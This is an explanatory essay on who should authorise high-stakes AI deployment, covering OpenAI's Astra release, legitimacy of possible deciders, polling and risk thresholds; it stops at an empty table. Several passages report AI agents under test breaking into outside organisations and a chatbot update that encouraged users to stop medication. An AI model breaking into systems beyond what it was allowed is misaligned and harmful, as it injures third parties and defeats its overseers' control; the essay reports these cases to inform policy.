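# Authorising high-stakes AI deployment: legitimacy, political pressure and remedies for failed approvals

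## What an authorisation decision is and when AI needs one

An authorisation decision settles whether an AI system may be used, by whom and on what terms. For most software, no one outside the company that sells it makes such a decision. The decision is harder for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some can now help attackers break into well-defended computer systems, and the same skill helps defenders. Someone has to decide whether to authorise these models before anyone can be sure which effect will be larger.

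OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 with a model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability, a level in its own safety rules that triggers extra safeguards. Astra then scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 newer ones, and during that test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, with the most advanced cyber functions open at first only to a small group of testers. OpenAI released the model two days later. It had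 written the threshold, run the tests, judged the safeguards and approved the release itself, and it stood to earn money from approval.

### Authorisation and its neighbours

Authorisation is a decision that a deployment may begin, continue or resume, made by a body with power over that deployment. OpenAI has that power over Astra because it owns the model. A state can have that power by law, or in practice by applying pressure.

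Notification is less demanding than authorisation because a developer tells an authority what it is doing but does not have to wait for an answer. New York's RAISE Act works this way. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. They do not need official approval to release a model, but they can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

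In a voluntary review, an outside body examines the model and the developer remains free to ignore the result. President Trump set one up in June 2026 through *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which lets developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under a separate clause, nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. Whether such a review stays voluntary depends on what a developer expects to happen if it declines. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for the company's GPT-5.6 (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). If that account is right, the review had in practice become an authorisation.

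Certification is a statement by an assessor that a product or company meets a standard. It blocks uncertified products only where a law or a buyer requires it. Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court makes the developer pay for it. The prospect of paying can make a developer careful, but the remedy works only if a victim can prove the cause and the defendant has enough money, and a large enough disaster could leave both conditions unmet.

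Legal labels are a poor guide to these differences. The US *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how federal agencies act, defines "license" to include permits, certificates, approvals and registrations. The practical test is whether the developer can go ahead without permission. The clearest case where it cannot is approval regulation, under which no product may reach the market until a regulator has seen the required tests and permitted it. Approval regulation for frontier models remains a proposal in the United States.

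### What the decision covers

"May we deploy it?" is really several questions, because a model passes through stages and each can have its own gate.

The earliest point at which AI needs authorisation is during training. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's internal safety rules, the company may not deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical threshold, the same condition also applies during development, even if no release is planned. Harm can occur before release, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back its largest run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the need for stronger safeguards at every stage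 of training to that incident and to the early evidence about Astra.

The next stage is internal use, when the developer's employees may give a model wide access to code and computers, and the model may help build its successor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes an evaluation before this stage that can block internal use. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, announced several gates on 30 November 2026. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company delayed early training of its next model from November to January, introduced a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may work on AI research, and paused the general release of new advanced models.

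A developer can take a middle course by releasing a model only to selected customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to a group that included Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and fix flaws. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had no plan to make the model generally available.

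A developer can release a model to the public in two ways. If it runs the model only on its own computers, it can later cut off access. If it publishes the weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which are enough to run it, anyone can copy them, and no later order will reach every copy. People who hold the weights can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this the proliferation problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early proposal for government oversight of such models. Theft of the weights has the same result without anyone having decided to publish them, so a decision to train a dangerous model already carries some of the risk of publishing it. Cutting off access to a model on the developer's computers does not fully reverse its release either, because closing an account does not undo an attack that its holder has already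 carried out.

The last stage is use in one domain, such as medicine or road traffic. The question here is narrower, such as whether the software reads certain scans well enough, and a good result is little evidence about any other use. The setting can also raise the stakes. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who study how people might lose control of AI systems, count critical national infrastructure, the military and AI research itself as high-stakes contexts. They also consider what a system could do in its surroundings and what its operators authorise it to do. An unchanged model may therefore need a new authorisation decision when someone connects it to a power grid.

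Authorising "a model" is awkward because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a system's abilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power it gets while working. Their example is a Californian bill, vetoed in September 2024, that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. They conclude that the law should apply to large developers and put less weight on models or uses. Their argument concerns what brings a developer under the rules and leaves open how strict the rules should be, so it does not count against requiring approval. It does mean that a permission has to name the version, tools and users it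 covers, or nobody will know when it no longer applies.

### When permission in advance is justified

Prior authorisation is a restrictive form of regulation, and European law limits its use. Article 9 of *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), on services in the EU's internal market, lets a member state require authorisation for a service only if the scheme does not discriminate against the provider, an overriding reason of public interest justifies it, and no less restrictive measure would be enough, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late to be effective. The directive was not written with frontier models in mind, but its last condition is a good way to decide which AI systems need authorisation. A supplier can repair a bad spam filter after users complain, but a model that can attack many hardened systems without a person guiding each step could do its damage before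 any inspection.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that frontier models belong on the second side of that line for three reasons: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and escape notice, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and capabilities spread. But if tests can miss a dangerous capability, a decision made in advance also rests on weak evidence, and approval may give false reassurance. They therefore proposed repeating the risk assessment when new information arrives after release, so authorisation has to include decisions that a deployment may continue or resume.

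### The possible outcomes

A decider has more than two answers available.

- Approval: the deployment may go ahead as proposed.
- Conditional approval: it may go ahead within limits on users, uses or time, or with required safeguards. Astra's release was of this kind.
- Postponement: the decider gives no final answer yet and waits for more evidence or better safeguards.
- Refusal: the deployment may not go ahead as proposed.
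- Suspension: a deployment already under way must stop for the time being, as when US export controls took Anthropic's Fable model out of public use in June 2026.
- Withdrawal: the decider ends a permission it gave earlier, and the developer needs a new one to start again.

One decision can combine several of these. Anthropic's choice in April was a conditional approval for the organisations that received Mythos Preview and a refusal for everyone else. Postponement is the hardest to classify, because without a date or a test it can last as long as a refusal without the decider having to defend one. In September 2026 OpenAI held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Anthropic set both a date and a test for its November delay, which it would extend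 if progress on safety and security was not satisfactory by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

### Failed approvals and the two errors

"Failed approval" can mean an application that the decider refused or an approval that proved wrong. A refused applicant needs reasons and a way to try again. After a wrong approval, somebody has to stop the deployment, if that is still possible, and look after the people it harmed.

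Many refusals will be right. The two possible mistakes are refusing a safe system and approving a dangerous one, and they harm different people.

When a decider refuses a safe system, the developer loses revenue and everyone who would have benefited goes without. Some of those people may be exposed to the same harm the decider feared. For example, a hospital may keep software flaws that the model would have found. Most of them will never know what they missed. When a decider approves a dangerous system, much of the harm falls on outsiders who had no say. This can happen well before release, when someone lets a test go ahead and it harms a third party. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists examples from three developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations; Google disclosed that its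 Gemini had entered three companies during a security test; and Meta's Muse got into another company after a tester's misconfiguration left it with internet access.

For a given body of evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer wrong approvals but more wrong refusals. Only better evidence reduces both. The same trade-off applies to each request Astra handles. In OpenAI's own tests, which used prompts designed to get round the safeguards, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also warned that the extra checks would sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security, and would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. It chose to err towards refusal and loosen the checks later. A regulator would probably also err towards refusal, but for a less admirable reason, since the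 public can see the victims of a bad approval and seldom sees those of a bad refusal. A developer short of revenue is instead tempted to err towards approval.

### Who decides today

Whoever makes the authorisation decision therefore needs more than technical skill. Legitimacy is a body's right, as distinct from its power, to make decisions that bind others. Political feasibility is how likely an arrangement is to be adopted and kept, given the actors and their interests.

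In the United States, the Trump administration gained a say over the release of GPT-5.6 within weeks by asking, without a vote in any legislature. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, objects that Congress never explicitly granted such authority and that the rules are secret. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to this administration, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. The review framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center's article. A mandatory scheme would need a new or existing statute behind it, as a commentary on the June order argued in Just Security, a law journal. A new statute would have a much stronger claim to authority than the current arrangement, and apparently the public's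 support. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which favours strong legislation, four in five Americans want AI safety rules even if they slow development. But the president could veto a new statute, and by Wiblin's count an override would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

For now, the power to authorise AI deployment is divided among several parties, and two of the four that could hold it have little or no control over frontier models as such.

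| Who holds the gate | A current example |
|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists |
| Executive government | The Trump administration had OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 and cleared a broad launch in July, as the Center for American Progress recounts |
| Regulator | None for frontier models in the United States; in medicine, the Food and Drug Administration reviews many AI-based devices before sale |
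| Private certifier | None with power to stop a release; the nearest thing is the annual independent audit that Illinois will require from 2028, which the lawyer Jonathan Tam, in *United States*, describes |

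## Decide who may authorise: legitimacy and political feasibility

OpenAI could release Astra because it owned the model, but ownership does not justify putting at risk a hospital that has never dealt with the company. Anyone who authorises a frontier model imposes a risk on outsiders and owes them a reason to accept the decision even if they think it is wrong.

### Grounds for imposing a risk on others

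A patient who joins a drug trial hears about the risks, consents to them and can leave later. Developers can't release a frontier model on those terms, because its misuse could hurt almost anyone, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. To resolve this deadlock, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people have a right not to be put at risk by others. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Most people accept the danger from other people's cars, for example, because they benefit from road traffic themselves. On this view, it is not enough for a model's total benefits to exceed its total harms. Hospital patients whose records an attacker could steal using the model must also stand to gain from the arrangement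 under which it was released.

A democratic mandate replaces individual consent with a collective choice, which also binds people who voted the other way. But voters choose between parties on dozens of issues at once, and foreigners and future generations have no vote. A decider can also appeal to fair procedure: it announces its rules beforehand, hears the people affected, gives reasons and lets them object. It may still reach a bad decision. It can claim competence, as an engineer can claim to know whether a bridge will stand, but knowing how likely a harm is does not settle how much of it other people should have to bear. Finally, it can point to good results.

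Political scientists sort these grounds into three kinds. Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished input legitimacy, or government by the people, from output legitimacy, or government for the people. Vivien Schmidt, in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), added throughput legitimacy, which concerns whether the process between the vote and the result is effective, open, accountable and accessible to those it affects. Consent and mandate are forms of input, fair procedure is throughput, and competence is a reason to expect good output. Schmidt also argued that strong input can make up for weak output, and strong output for weak input. In her account, a good process can't make up for the lack of both a mandate and results, but a secretive or corrupt process can discredit a body that has both.

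Good results are a particularly weak basis for a decider's authority to approve frontier models. A decider whose approvals carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 60 per cent chance of going ten years without one (0.95 to the tenth power), and its record would then look the same as a careful decider's. When harms are rare and very large, legitimacy therefore has to depend more on input and throughput.

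People can also take part after release. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that anyone affected by a system should be able to report problems to an administrator, who looks for patterns across the reports and acts on them. They begin with the example of an April 2025 ChatGPT update that encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI did not catch the fault before release and withdrew the update about a week later, after users complained online. Such reports add to throughput legitimacy where the harm is small and repeated, but they do not help when a harm is irreversible the first time it happens.

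Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane worked out a more detailed test in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). They had in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which bind people who share no common electorate. They ask whether:

- democratic states continue to consent to the institution;
- it refrains from persistent violations of basic human rights;
- it brings benefits that feasible alternatives would not;
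- its conduct matches its own stated procedures and aims;
- it is open enough for outsiders to check its work and to dispute the terms on which it answers for itself.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that an institution's claim to legitimacy is stronger the more of these standards it meets and the more fully it meets them. They do not require it to meet every standard in full.

### Seven candidates

**The developer** knows the model best and can stop it fastest. No outsider could have suspected as early as OpenAI did that Astra might reach the Critical level. But the people at risk gave the developer no mandate, and it profits from approval. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argues that private companies should not decide what risks society bears. The public seems to agree. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 US adults in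 September 2026, 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A developer can let in outside evaluators, which improves the process (throughput legitimacy) but gives the people at risk no more say (input legitimacy). It has a much stronger claim to refuse deployment than to approve it, because holding back its own product puts no new risk on anyone.

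**A minister**, or in the United States a cabinet secretary, answers to an elected government, sees secret intelligence and can act within hours. The same freedom to act lets a minister reward friends and punish critics. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's Fable off the market, Transformer could not tell whether the department feared the model or wanted to hurt a company it disliked. A statute could guard against such abuse by tying the power to published criteria and written reasons, but the minister's legitimacy would then depend on the legislature having acted.

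**An independent agency** combines expertise with some distance from elections and company revenue. But its staff are unelected, and the industry may come to steer its decisions by supplying much of its information and many of its staff's future jobs. The usual defence of the agency's legitimacy is that the legislature creates it, defines its task and can change both. This defence works for technical findings but is weaker for decisions about how much risk to tolerate. Those decisions depend on values, so the legislature should make them itself, at least in outline.

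**A legislature** has the strongest domestic mandate of the seven. It is slow, has little technical knowledge and could not examine every new version of a model, but it can write the rule and leave individual cases to another body. It is harder to answer the objection that a national legislature represents only its own voters, while an American model can harm people in Kenya.

**A court** hears both sides in public and must give reasons for its decision. But it acts only after somebody sues, and judges are poorly placed to weigh test results on cyberattacks. They can appoint experts, but a better solution is that another body should make the initial decision and courts should review it.

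**A citizens' assembly** is a group of residents, chosen by lot, who hear experts and deliberate before making a recommendation. It comes closer than any election to the informed consent of the people at risk. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that an assembly asks everyone outside it to defer blindly to people they did not choose. Whoever picks the experts can also bias the outcome. Ireland avoided the first problem by giving voters the final decision. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, parliament took up the question, and two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. An assembly could advise on tolerable risk in the same way, but it would be too slow to rule on each model.

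**An international body** is the only candidate that could represent most of the people a frontier model endangers. But no world electorate exists to give it a mandate, and a powerful state can ignore it. Buchanan and Keohane argue that without such a mandate, the continuing consent of democratic states and openness to outside criticism are enough for now. Their standard does not require China's consent, but a body for frontier AI could hardly work without it.

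None of the seven does well on every criterion. Most of the replies work by dividing the job, so that one body sets the rule, another applies it and a third hears complaints.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

One prominent proposal would give scientists and the public a direct say. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, launched the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'*). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that development "will be done safely and controllably", and until the idea also had "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*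 (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. Because the prohibition applies to development, both conditions would have to be met well before release.

The signatories range from the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 beside the Statement, apparently the number of signatures. Signatories interpret the Statement differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. These readings have the same practical effect if nobody can ever show that the two conditions hold, because Russell's requirement then becomes a ban.

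Measuring **scientific consensus** requires deciding who counts as a relevant scientist, what they must agree on and how many must agree. Many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that want to build them, so barring interested parties from voting would also exclude their knowledge. The phrase "will be done safely" also goes beyond a scientific finding, because it is a forecast of how particular companies and governments will behave. A workable version might put one fixed question to a panel chosen in advance and publish the dissents. If the rule required 90 per cent agreement, slightly more than a tenth of the panel could block approval.

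The public would also have to believe the panel. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 and found that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party, although attitudes to AI were not polarised.

**Public buy-in.** The institute's own poll shows how hard public buy-in is to interpret. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and classed 64 per cent as "not bought in" to superhuman AI. Hardin presents that figure as the share who want development to wait for scientific agreement on safety. But it includes the 30 per cent of respondents who said that nobody should ever develop the technology, which leaves about 34 per cent who would wait for proof. If the 30 per cent never changed their minds, support could not exceed 70 per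 cent however good the science became, and a two-thirds threshold would require almost everyone else to agree.

Survey answers also depend on the alternative offered, so a government could get the answer it wanted by choosing the question. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. In that survey, 63 per cent preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21 per cent preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that the polling firm Data for Progress found 68 per cent support in September for a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a Politico poll from the same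 month in which 48 per cent supported a pause and 31 per cent supported continuing.

A fairer measurement would fix the wording and the alternatives beforehand and let people hear both sides before answering. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland did something close to this with 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. Respondents were persuaded by the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still supported five proposals for regulating AI. A referendum would have more authority than any survey, but someone would have to decide which public should vote. Support for a pause ranged from 45 to 51 per cent across the six countries in the Politico poll, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), and approval in one of those countries would not amount to consent from the other five.

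The Statement does not name anyone to certify that either condition holds. The prohibition stays in place until someone does, so anyone who can delay certification has a veto. That could be a minority of scientists, a government that never schedules the vote, or a committee that cannot agree on the question. Supporters may well want this, given what they think is at stake, but it is still a reason to name the certifying body before adopting the rule.

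### Whom the public wants to decide

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine "whether and how to develop advanced AI". International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and the companies developing the technology. About half of respondents chose one of the two kinds of scientific organisation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Among the 15 per cent who knew least about what AI can already do, technology companies came first.

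Later polls gave respondents different choices. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute found that 62 per cent preferred government-led safety standards and 24 per cent company-led ones, while 65 per cent preferred required government review and 22 per cent voluntary review. Support for required review was lower among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50 per cent. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that, in July, 80 per cent of 1,690 US adults supported federal authority to block a risky system and 89 per cent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment.

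Three polls from September 2026 show how much the menu matters:

- Most of the 1,277 US adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports.
- Given the option of shared responsibility, the 2,051 adults in a CBS News/YouGov survey tended to want companies and government to manage AI together, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
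- Voters of both parties said that the American public should decide and Silicon Valley billionaires should not, according to Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*. That poll of 1,502 registered voters was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns on AI safety, and few people would side with the billionaires in that pairing.

Polls show that majorities do not want companies to decide alone, but they do not settle who should decide instead. People can want government to decide without having confidence in the one in office. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling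 of the issue.

Buchanan and Keohane distinguish between an institution having the right to rule and people believing that it does. Polls measure the belief. That belief matters a good deal for feasibility, because a body that most people reject will struggle to get its decisions obeyed. But a popular body can still act without reasons or mistreat a minority.

### What is impossible and what is merely unlikely

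*Political Feasibility* (Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, 2012) gives a way to assess the common objection that Congress will never pass the more legitimate arrangements. Hard constraints, such as logic and the laws of nature, rule an arrangement out. Soft constraints, such as economic interests, institutions and culture, make success less likely, and people can change them over time. An arrangement that breaks no hard constraint is feasible in the yes-or-no sense, and we can then ask how feasible it is compared with others.

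No regulator can get informed consent from eight billion people before each release, and for practical purposes that is a hard constraint. A federal licensing statute faces only soft constraints, including a possible presidential veto, and these can shift quickly. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and some Republicans have joined them in proposals to slow AI down, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). The article also reports no clear consensus on which ideas should go into a law. Public support may be shallower than the headline figures suggest, since AI came last among the 13 issues Gold's respondents said they cared about. Party strategists hope this will change. Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group, spent $6.5 million in the midterms on candidates who wanted more regulation, according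 to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*.

For Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, an arrangement is more feasible the more likely people are to succeed if they try to bring it about. The likelihood that it will be adopted and kept also depends on whether they try. An official planning for next year needs this overall forecast, which accounts for people's unwillingness to act, but a senator who could pass a bill and prefers not to cannot use the forecast as an excuse.

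### Three rules for choosing

The more legitimate way to authorise AI deployment can be the less likely one to be adopted. The standard example is legislation, which is more legitimate than executive action but slower. On a Friday evening in June 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. Transformer accepted that governments should be able to block dangerous models, but objected that this order relied on an export law meant for something else and had no formal tests or agreed thresholds behind it. A statute could fix all of these problems, but Congress had still not passed one six months later.

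**Legitimacy as a minimum.** Under this rule, a decider lists the conditions that any arrangement must meet, then picks the most feasible one that meets them. The conditions might include legal authority meant for the purpose, published criteria, written reasons and a way to challenge the decision. On Transformer's account, the June order fails at least the first two, so the rule favours legislation even if it takes years. The rule protects people from a government that invokes danger to escape its own laws. Its weakness is that the developer decides while everyone waits for Congress, and the developer has no public mandate either. The conditions must therefore apply to the existing arrangement as well, and if no arrangement meets them, the rule can't be used to choose one.

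**Trading legitimacy against feasibility.** Here the decider scores each option for legitimacy and multiplies the score by the option's chance of adoption. Suppose executive action scores 3 out of 10 and has a 90 per cent chance, which gives 2.7, while a statute scores 9 and has a 25 per cent chance, which gives 2.25. Executive action ranks higher unless the statute's chance rises above 30 per cent. A change of control in Congress could plausibly move the estimate that far, so a choice made in June might need reversing in January.

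This rule's main attraction is that it always yields an answer. But the scores have no natural unit, and Schmidt's point about throughput suggests that some faults cannot be offset by strengths elsewhere. The rule also rewards obstruction, because a president who threatens to veto the statute lowers its chances of becoming law and so improves the score of his own order. One remedy is to estimate the statute's chances as if the president did not oppose it, and to require him to justify his opposition.

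**A weaker arrangement with an end date.** The government acts now under the powers it has, and the order expires on a fixed day unless the legislature replaces or renews it. In the example, the Commerce Department could have suspended Fable for 60 days and published its reasons, and a general power to suspend models could have lapsed after a year. This deals with an urgent danger without making the emergency measures permanent. But temporary powers tend to last. Congress set 16 provisions of the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

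The rule for what happens when the power expires matters more than the expiry date, because it determines who gains from stalling the statute. Developers gain if the power lapses, and the executive gains if it continues until Congress acts. Requiring a recorded vote in the legislature for any renewal at least makes legislators accountable for the extension.

For a danger that is near and hard to reverse, the end-date rule is the best of the three if it includes a small part of the minimum. Even in a 60-day order, the government can state what it fears, what evidence would persuade it to lift the order and where the developer can object. It can do this within days and without a new statute. When the danger is years away, there is little reason to accept a weaker arrangement, because there is time to legislate first.

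## Set the risk threshold

Whoever has the authority to approve a frontier model still needs a limit on acceptable risk, preferably one set before anyone knows which company's model will be judged against it. The limit can't be zero, because the same model skills that help defenders also help attackers.

### From a tolerated risk to a testable ability

Developers have mostly set limits on what a model can do, such as OpenAI's Critical level for cyber capability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that these capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, while a risk threshold is the highest tolerated combination of likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a developer might set a risk threshold under which a model may add no more than a 1 in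 1,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people, and a capability threshold at the ability to break into a hospital network without expert help. Testers can check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold far more easily than whether it has crossed a risk threshold.

Their method derives the capability threshold from the risk threshold. The decision-maker first states how much risk they will tolerate. Analysts then build a risk model by tracing the paths from an AI model's capabilities to the harm and estimating how likely each step is. Finally, they look for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the tolerated level.

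As an invented example, suppose 50 groups a year would like to use the model to attack hospitals, and the developer's account checks and refusals stop all but five. Suppose also that one successful break-in in 50 leads to 1,000 deaths. If the model raises each group's chance of breaking in by *s*, it adds roughly 5 × *s* × 0.02, or 0.1*s*, to the yearly chance of disaster. That reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 when *s* is one percentage point. The capability threshold is then the level of skill at which the model gives an amateur group that much help. If better safeguards let through only one group in 100 instead of one in ten, *s* could rise to ten points before the risk became intolerable.

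The same ability can be tolerable with strong safeguards but not with weak ones. A developer that picks a capability threshold without a risk model can't tell whether the threshold is too strict or too loose. Koessler and colleagues thought developers in 2024 were mostly asking whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paying too little attention to how likely that harm was.

### Why not apply the risk threshold directly?

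Other industries usually compare a risk estimate with a limit and add safeguards if the estimate is too high. Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in doing this for AI. The limit would apply to the harm society cares about rather than to an ability that may turn out to be harmless. It could use the same unit for different dangers, so that a company does not spend heavily on preventing biological attacks while tolerating ten times as much risk from cyberattacks. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that an unwelcome estimate is acceptable after all. And developers could still look for cheaper or better safeguards, because the rule would not prescribe any.

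The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, so the numbers come from risk models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers. In the hospital example, the added risk would be ten times higher if 500 groups wanted to attack instead of 50, and no developer knows which figure is closer. A hard limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend when the risk is this uncertain.

 

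Two other objections are weaker. One is that a general-purpose technology has too many effects for its maker to answer for, but a regulator can specify which effects count, much as courts do when they decide how far liability extends. The other is that any limit involves painful value judgements, such as how much to spend to save a life. Companies already make those judgements, without stating them, whenever they release a model.

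Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds and may inform release decisions, but should not determine either on their own until risk estimates improve. Because a limit that only informs a decision is easy to ignore, they propose attaching a consequence to crossing it, such as a duty to notify the board or the regulator, which could then have a veto.

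### What developers and regulators have adopted

Developers have adopted capability thresholds but mostly haven't stated the level of risk those thresholds should be based on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds remain the most common way to express acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 4 per cent for setting a risk tolerance. The developer had ruled out certain risks of "severe harm" without defining the term, and had promised to bring risk to an "appropriate" level.

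Voluntary guidance has not filled the gap. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) makes setting risk-tolerance thresholds a high-priority step. It cites advice from the US standards institute NIST that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present, until those risks can be sufficiently managed. Developers who follow this advice can still decide for themselves what "sufficiently" means.

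The European Union has gone further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the requirements. A developer that signs the code must define measurable tiers of model capability for each specified danger, and may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The developer must explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests missed an ability or users get round its safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and then assess the risks again.

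CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose the acceptable level of risk themselves but have to do so in advance. This makes it harder to change the level in the week before a launch. A company can still set a high level from the start, and the code accepts estimates as loose as "moderate" or "probability: unlikely". Two companies could both comply while tolerating very different risks, and an outsider might not be able to tell.

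Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, say that no major AI framework states acceptable risk in numbers. They want a public authority to set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions it covers, and engineers to check whether a system complies. This separates the value judgement from the measurement and fits the earlier argument that a legislature should decide at least the outline of tolerable risk. Setting the number does not ensure that a developer can show its model meets it. Draft US bills that would define thresholds by harm have not become law.

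Many developers instead measure marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. This makes sense for cyberattacks, which happened long before AI, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers use different baselines. If each company compares its model with its competitors' latest, every release can look like a small step, yet twenty releases that each raise the risk by 10 per cent would multiply it by nearly seven. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a named year, would show the total increase.

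### The figures other fields use

Several older industries do have numbers. They measure different things, so the unit matters as much as the figure.

| Field | Limit or goal | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
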